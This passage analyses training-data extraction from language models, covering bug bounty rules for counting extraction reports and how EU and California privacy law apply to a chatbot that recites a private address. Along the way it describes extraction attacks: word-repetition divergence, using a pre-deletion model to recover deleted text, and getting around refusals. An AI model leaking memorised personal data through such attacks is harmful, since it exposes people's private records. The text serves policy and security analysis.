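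*Obliviate* (2025) has the narrower aim of stopping a model from reproducing chosen passages word for word. It sharply reduced exact matches while maintaining the model's general performance. This helps a publisher worried about copying more than a patient whose diagnosis the model can still paraphrase. The method would also make researchers' work harder, because verbatim output is the best available proof that a model trained on a text.

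Even full retraining has a weakness if the old model is still available. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, 2025) compared a model from before the deletion with the retrained one and used the differences to guide extraction of the deleted text, which doubled the success rate in some cases. An attacker needs access to both versions, which is easy to get for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A vendor that retires the old version of a hosted chatbot is much less exposed to this attack.

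A vendor can block a prompt within days, and perhaps one person's number just as quickly. To reduce memorization itself, it has to train the model differently, and so far models trained with a strong guarantee against memorization have lagged several years behind others in quality.

### Is one person's record a discrete bug?

OpenAI cited this kind of difficulty as its reason for excluding model safety issues from its security bounty. In its July 2024 rules, it wrote that these issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that addressing them often takes substantial research. That is a fair description of memorization as a whole, but a poor one of the gap that Breitenbach and Wood found, which OpenAI closed in five days.

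Extracting one person's record falls somewhere in between. Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks mostly don't apply to it.

A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, but a leaked private record harms someone else. Two jailbreaks may use the same trick in different words, but two reports that reveal the same person's medical history are easy to match. Brown and Jaycox also wrote that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing all of them may be infeasible. A model has memorized only a finite number of records, though possibly a very large one.

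A record is therefore easier to identify and count than a jailbreak, but no easier to remove. The vendor can add it to an output filter the same day, but the record stays in the parameters until the company trains a new model. OpenAI's argument seems to me a convincing reason not to promise a complete fix, but a much weaker reason to reject the report.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty comes closer to accepting extraction reports, since it can reward flaws it doesn't list if they have a discrete fix. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top payment is $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible issues reported with clear recommended steps. A researcher who reports an extraction there should therefore propose a specific fix, such as a pattern for the prompt filter to block.

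Vendors sometimes pay for flaws they can't fully fix. In 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks to $50,000, in a private program with a predefined challenge. A vendor could run a similar contest for extraction by planting random strings in its training data and paying for methods that recover them, so researchers wouldn't need to extract real people's records.

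### Known issues and duplicates

Google's October 2023 criteria excluded "issues that we already know about". Google must have meant something narrower than memorization in general, because the same criteria invite reports of extraction. Every large developer knows that its models memorize text, and Google publishes measurements of it. If that knowledge disqualified a report, no extraction could earn a reward.

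Google has already reported that repeating a single character makes Gemini 2.5 diverge more than half the time, so a report of only that would probably count as known. A confidential medical record in the resulting text would be a stronger candidate for a new finding, because Google said the matches it saw were often boilerplate.

A researcher can't check in advance which problems Google already knows about. As of February 2025, Google closed reports of problems that it had already found internally, that another researcher had already reported, or whose impact was small enough that it accepted the risk. When it closes a report, it gives a reason and lets the researcher reply.

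The bounty platforms have more detailed advice on duplicates, though they wrote it for ordinary software. As of August 2026, Bugcrowd's *Earning Cash Rewards* limits cash to the first person who reports a bug, but later reporters may get points toward their standing on the platform. In *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, a guide from the platform Intigriti, Anderson suggests deciding whether two reports describe the same bug by asking whether the fix for the first would also have fixed the second.

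Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* uses a similar test. Ten SQL injection flaws in different parts of a website usually need ten repairs, so they earn ten rewards. If a site lacks a protection on all 50 pages and one change would add it everywhere, the flaw is systemic and only the first report earns a reward. Any page the change misses then counts as a new finding.

Bugcrowd also advises companies to base rewards on repairs to the underlying code rather than on blocking rules, which attackers will eventually get around. This is sensible for a website, where such a repair exists. For a language model, it could lead a vendor to treat all memorization as one systemic flaw and pay only the first person who ever reported it. But Bugcrowd's first principle is that a company should pay for any in-scope finding that causes it to make a change, so a vendor that adds a prompt filter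 because of such a finding should pay for it.

### Three reports

Suppose a vendor has paid a researcher for a prompt that makes its chatbot reveal a man's diagnosis, which the model memorized from a private chat. The prompt reveals somebody's private record in about one answer in 10,000. Three more reports then arrive:

- Report A uses a new prompt to reveal the same diagnosis.
- Report B uses the original prompt to reveal a different person's diagnosis.
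- Report C describes a new method that reveals a private record in about one answer in 100.

If the vendor pays $1,000 for each new finding, the payments depend on what it counts as one.

| What counts as one finding | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 for each new record |
| The prompt or method | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Memorization as a whole | $0 | $0 | $0 |

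The answer to Anderson's question depends on which fix the vendor chose, so the question doesn't settle the matter. If the vendor blocked the original prompt, it also stopped the attack in Report B, but those in Reports A and C still work. If it added the man's diagnosis to an output filter, it stopped only the attack in Report A. Retraining with differential privacy might have stopped all three. The vendor's choice of fix therefore also affects which researchers it pays, perhaps unintentionally.

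Counting records has the worst side effects. It rewards researchers for collecting as many of other people's private records as they can, while the testing rules require them to stop at the first one. A researcher who obeys those rules would submit Report C with a single record and earn the same as for Report B, although the new method is far more dangerous. For a 95 percent chance of finding a private record, an attacker needs about 30,000 queries with the original prompt but only 299 with the new method.

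Counting every prompt as a separate finding has a simpler problem, because a researcher could replace "poem" with "company" and ask for another $1,000. Counting all memorization as one finding avoids both problems but leaves researchers no reason to report anything after the first payment. The divergence attack would have earned nothing under that rule, because researchers had known since the GPT-2 study that OpenAI's models memorize text.

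The most workable unit is probably the method, and two prompts would count as one method if the same change would block both. Repeating "poem" and repeating "company" would then be one finding, and the two-token strings would be another because OpenAI had to update its filter to stop them. The vendor could base the reward on how much the method raises the extraction rate. Report B would earn nothing under this approach, but the vendor would still have good reason to want it because it concerns a second person whose details need blocking.

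Google's older rules tend to favor reports of methods over reports of individual cases. Under the March 2025 version of its Google Abuse program rules, a technique for manipulating Google Maps ratings with fake reviews qualifies, but a report that one business has fake ratings does not. The same rules let Google's panel split one report into several bugs or combine related reports into a single reward. Google's 2025 AI program adds a bonus for novelty, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, which would also favor Report C.

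None of these rules specifies whether extraction findings are counted by record, prompt or method. The rules pay only the first reporter and pay nothing for known issues, but the vendor decides what it already knew and which reports are the same. Anderson advises companies to give triage staff a list of known issues beforehand and to explain any decision to reject a report as a duplicate, because researchers who feel cheated tend to move to another program.

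## When is extraction a matter for privacy law?

Suppose a teacher in Vienna moved house three years ago. Her choir's website listed her old address until she asked the choir to take the page down. A friend who hunts for bugs finds that a chatbot, with web search switched off, still gives that address to anyone who asks where the teacher lives. A bounty program may well reject the report because the address used to be on the open web. Under European privacy law, the first question is whether the information relates to an identifiable person, and the address clearly does.

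### Personal data doesn't have to be secret

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) treats any information relating to an identified or identifiable person as personal data. The information doesn't have to be secret, sensitive or harmful. Marta's name next to a street address is personal data even if the address is out of date.

Information about a person can be personal data even if it is public. When a company obtains someone's data from another source, the GDPR generally requires it to tell the person what the source was and whether it was publicly accessible. The requirement to say whether the source was public would be pointless if the law didn't cover public data.

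Public availability does matter when a regulator decides whether a company may use the data. Every use needs a legal basis, and AI developers often rely on one called legitimate interest. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, sets out a three-part test for it. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the person's own interests and rights must not outweigh it. In the last step, regulators can consider whether the data was public, what the person could reasonably expect, and whether they knew it was online. A developer might pass this test for training on the choir's website but fail it for disclosing a private person's address to strangers.

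Privacy law can also apply to outputs that a bounty program would dismiss as hallucinations. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether a false statement about someone is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. If the chatbot had made up an address for Marta and presented it as fact, her friend could not have claimed a bounty, but Marta could still have a complaint about accuracy.

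### Does a recited address count as a data breach?

A company has extra duties after a personal data breach. The GDPR defines this as a breach of security that causes the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or lets someone see or receive it without authorization. An unlawful disclosure is therefore a personal data breach only if it results from a failure of security.

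The argument that the chatbot's answer is a breach rests on the vendor's safeguards. The GDPR requires security that fits the risk, including the ability to keep data confidential. If a vendor trains its chatbot to refuse requests for private addresses, and someone gets around the refusal by asking it to repeat a word, a protective measure has failed and a stranger has received personal data. The disclosure doesn't have to be intentional, because the GDPR's definition of a breach covers accidents. Nasr and colleagues also described ChatGPT's memorization as a vulnerability, a term from security.

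The opposing argument is that no security measure failed. The vendor collected the address, trained the model on it, and runs a product that answers questions from what the model retains. If an ordinary question brings out the address, the product has worked as built, and any violation lies in how the vendor chose to use the data. Similarly, a newspaper that prints a private address may violate privacy law even though nobody has breached its security. It is also hard to name a security measure that protected the address when it was on a choir's public website.

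The second argument seems stronger for Marta's address, since her friend only had to ask for it. The first argument becomes stronger if a tester had to defeat a safeguard meant to protect personal data, and it is strongest when the text comes from private chats. So a breach in the legal sense is fairly close to the breach of confidentiality that bounty programs look for, but the law's definition of personal data covers much more than what those programs consider sensitive.

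If the vendor has a breach, it must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. It must record every breach, including those it doesn't have to report. The UK kept the 72-hour deadline in its own version of the rule, *Notification of a personal data breach to the Commissioner*. The 72 hours can start with a bounty report, so triage staff who receive a credible leak of private chats need to tell the privacy office immediately, even if they haven't decided on a reward. The vendor might not need to report a leak of an address that Marta left three years ago, but leaking the current address of someone hiding from a violent partner would be a high risk.

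The European Commission proposed looser breach-notification rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would have 96 hours to notify the regulator and would have to report only high-risk breaches (Osborne Clarke, *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus*, 2025). A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expected the extra day to make very little difference to most companies. The higher threshold could matter more for extraction, since a leak of one person's ordinary contact details would rarely meet it.

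No European court has settled how the definition applies to chatbots, although one case came close. On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's regulator, the Garante, opened an investigation after press reports about the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). It fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including failing to notify it of the breach. The bug was a software fault like Meta's, not memorization, but a ruling might still have clarified what a chatbot company must report.

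The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 without reaching that question. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on February 15, 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland, even though the alleged violations were already over (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). It never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or failed to report a breach, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out.

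### Does the model contain her address?

Everyone in this debate agrees that the GDPR can apply to the chatbot's answer, but regulators have disagreed about whether it also applies to the model when nobody is using it.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) takes the narrower view that a model stores no personal data. In its example, a model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its parameters reflect, among much else, that "ller" often follows "Mü". Hamburg considers this a fact about language rather than about Mia Müller. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

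The EU's Court of Justice has held that information counts as personal data only if someone could identify the person by means that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Hamburg's paper argued that extraction attacks may not meet either condition, because they take expertise and time and may violate German hacking law. It called the ChatGPT study's $200 cost misleading because that covered only the queries, not the researchers' skill, their working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

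Five months later the EDPB came to a different conclusion. It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form that hides the connection. To call a model anonymous, its developer must show that there is an insignificant likelihood, "for any data subject", that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators should judge this case by case, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A model open to the public may need to withstand more kinds of attack than one only a company's employees can use.

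The two positions lead to different rules for the model.

| Question | EDPB, December 2024 | Hamburg, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model contain personal data? | Yes, unless the likelihood of obtaining it is insignificant for every person in the training data | No |
| Where can a person's rights apply? | Potentially to the model as well as to inputs and outputs | To training data, inputs and outputs |
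| Can unlawful training affect later use of the model? | Yes, if personal data remains in it, depending on the case | No |

Hamburg's argument from tokens is too broad because it would also apply to an ordinary text file, which stores Mia's name as a series of numbers that each mean nothing alone. Hamburg's better point is that a model keeps no separate record of Mia that anyone could open or delete, and the EDPB largely accepts this. But a model can retain specific text without a separate record of it. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, could write out almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its opening words.

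The argument from effort is more persuasive, because most people's information probably can't be extracted from the model with a realistic amount of effort. The argument is weaker for people whose information can be extracted. The researchers needed nine terabytes of text to prove that ChatGPT's output was memorized, but a stranger who gets Marta's name and street from a chatbot can go there without that proof. The chatbot may also reveal these details by accident, when nobody is attacking it.

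*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so the test for each application is whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt. This gives sensible results, because people looking for Marta will very likely ask a chatbot where she lives, whereas few would ever repeat "jq_THREADS" 2,048 times. However, when researchers publish a working attack, they make its use more likely, so a model could stop qualifying as anonymous even though it hasn't changed.

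An extraction report is legal evidence as well as a bounty submission. The EDPB expects developers to document how well their models resist attack. A vendor that confirms an extraction of personal details will find it harder to claim to a regulator that its model is anonymous. It therefore has reason both to investigate such reports and to be careful about what it confirms.

The EDPB's opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts, and German regulators have continued to discuss the question. Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority expects providers to assess whether outsiders can obtain personal data as output, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) asked for comments until August 2025 in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal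 data in AI models* (2025).

EU lawmakers now seem to accept that models can retain personal data. The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position on the Digital Omnibus, refers to personal data that may "be retained in the AI system or the AI model". Under the draft, developers who find that a model has unintentionally memorized specially protected data, such as health information, would have to remove it. If removal were impossible or meant re-engineering the model, they would instead have to stop the data from influencing outputs or reaching other people, so an effective output block would be enough for a memorized diagnosis. This provision wouldn't cover Marta's address, because addresses aren't specially protected.

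EU member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. The privacy group noyb (2026) objects to another part of the text, which it says would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful by default. People would keep a right to object in specific cases. None of this is law yet, and negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own position.

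### What a request to the vendor can change

The GDPR gives Marta several rights against the company that runs the chatbot. She can ask whether it processes her data and get a copy, have inaccurate data corrected, and have data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. She can also object to processing based on legitimate interest. The company normally has a month to respond, and up to three for complex requests. Her friend can't use these rights for her without her permission.

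Correction is an awkward remedy for an old address. The statement "Marta Lind lives at 12 Gartengasse" is false, but to correct it fully she would have to tell the company where she lives now. Erasure suits her better because she wants the chatbot to give no address at all.

Vendors take such requests by email or through online forms. OpenAI, for example, has a privacy portal where people can ask it to remove their details from ChatGPT's answers. A vendor can remove details from a model's answers without changing the model's parameters.

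A complaint closed by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) shows what a person may get from an AI company. Someone had asked the company for their data and objected to its use in training. The company replied that it hadn't found the person's verified email address in its training data. It also agreed to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The regulator asked the person to say if they were dissatisfied, got no reply, and treated the complaint as settled.

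That is a real concession, but it has gaps. A search for an email address won't find a page that gives only a name and a street. A filter on future training doesn't change the current model, and it can match only details the person has supplied. Marta would have to give the company her old address so that it could filter it out.

For the current model, the usual remedy is an output filter that blocks a particular address, or a name and address together. Blocking a name alone is cruder because it affects everyone who shares the name and can hide accurate information about a public figure. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. A filter may also miss a misspelled name or an address written in another language.

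Suppression therefore does not remove the address from the model, and the only dependable way vendors have to do that is retraining. If Hamburg is right, the model never contained Marta's address, so she has no claim to its removal. If the EDPB is right, a regulator could ask for more than a filter, but it would still have to consider whether retraining a model to remove one old address was proportionate.

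### California's different line

In California, Marta would have a weaker claim over the address and perhaps a stronger argument about the model. The California Consumer Privacy Act excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information. The exclusion covers lawful government records and information that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the public. It also covers information disclosed by someone the person told, if the person didn't restrict it to a specific audience. An address that Marta gave her choir without restriction would probably be excluded. Even if it weren't, her right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from her, and the developer got the address from a website.

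Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) described Hamburg's paper as part of a possible transatlantic split. On whether models contain personal information, however, California's position is now closer to the EDPB's than to Hamburg's. Since January 2025, its law has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. A phone number memorized from a private chat could therefore be covered while still in the model, but the choir's old page probably wouldn't be.

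### One address, three desks

Marta's case could reach three separate groups of people, each with its own powers.

| Desk | What it decides | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's bounty program | Whether the finding meets the program's rules | Pay or credit the researcher and pass the flaw to engineers | Rule on Marta's legal rights |
| The vendor's privacy office | Whether and how to meet Marta's request | Search the training data, block the output and filter future training | Make a binding decision on whether the vendor broke the law |
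| The regulator | Whether the vendor complied with the GDPR | Order access, correction or erasure, restrict processing and impose fines | Award a bounty or damages |

The friend first reports the address to the bounty program. As with the phone number from a deleted page, Google or Microsoft might accept or reject it, while OpenAI and Anthropic would probably reject it as a model response. A helpful triager would forward the report to the privacy office, but another might only reject it as out of scope, and Marta could easily but wrongly take that to mean the vendor has done nothing wrong.

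She should therefore write to the privacy office herself, whatever the bounty program decides. She doesn't have to show that the address is sensitive or that her friend found a new attack. A dated transcript with the exact question will help the staff find the problem. She can ask them what they searched for, whether they will block the address in current outputs, and whether they will exclude it from later training. The vendor could cite freedom of expression to refuse to erase some statements about a politician, but that argument would be hard to make for a teacher's old address. She will most likely get an output block and a promise about future models.

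If the vendor refuses or doesn't answer, Marta can complain to Austria's regulator for free. If the vendor's EU base is in Dublin, the Irish regulator will normally lead the case and may get her a settlement like the one over the email address, but a contested case can take years. In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as murdering two of his children. The group wants OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so it stops producing inaccurate results. The case moved to Ireland and was still pending after a year and eight months, according to noyb.

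Regulators have had more success in changing how companies treat everyone's data. Within weeks of the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check. Under pressure from Ireland, Meta paused AI training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year and added output filtering before it resumed. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes both cases and notes that the annulled Italian fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period.

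The GDPR also lets Marta sue the vendor in an Austrian court without waiting for the regulator to finish. She could claim damages there if she can show that the violation harmed her.
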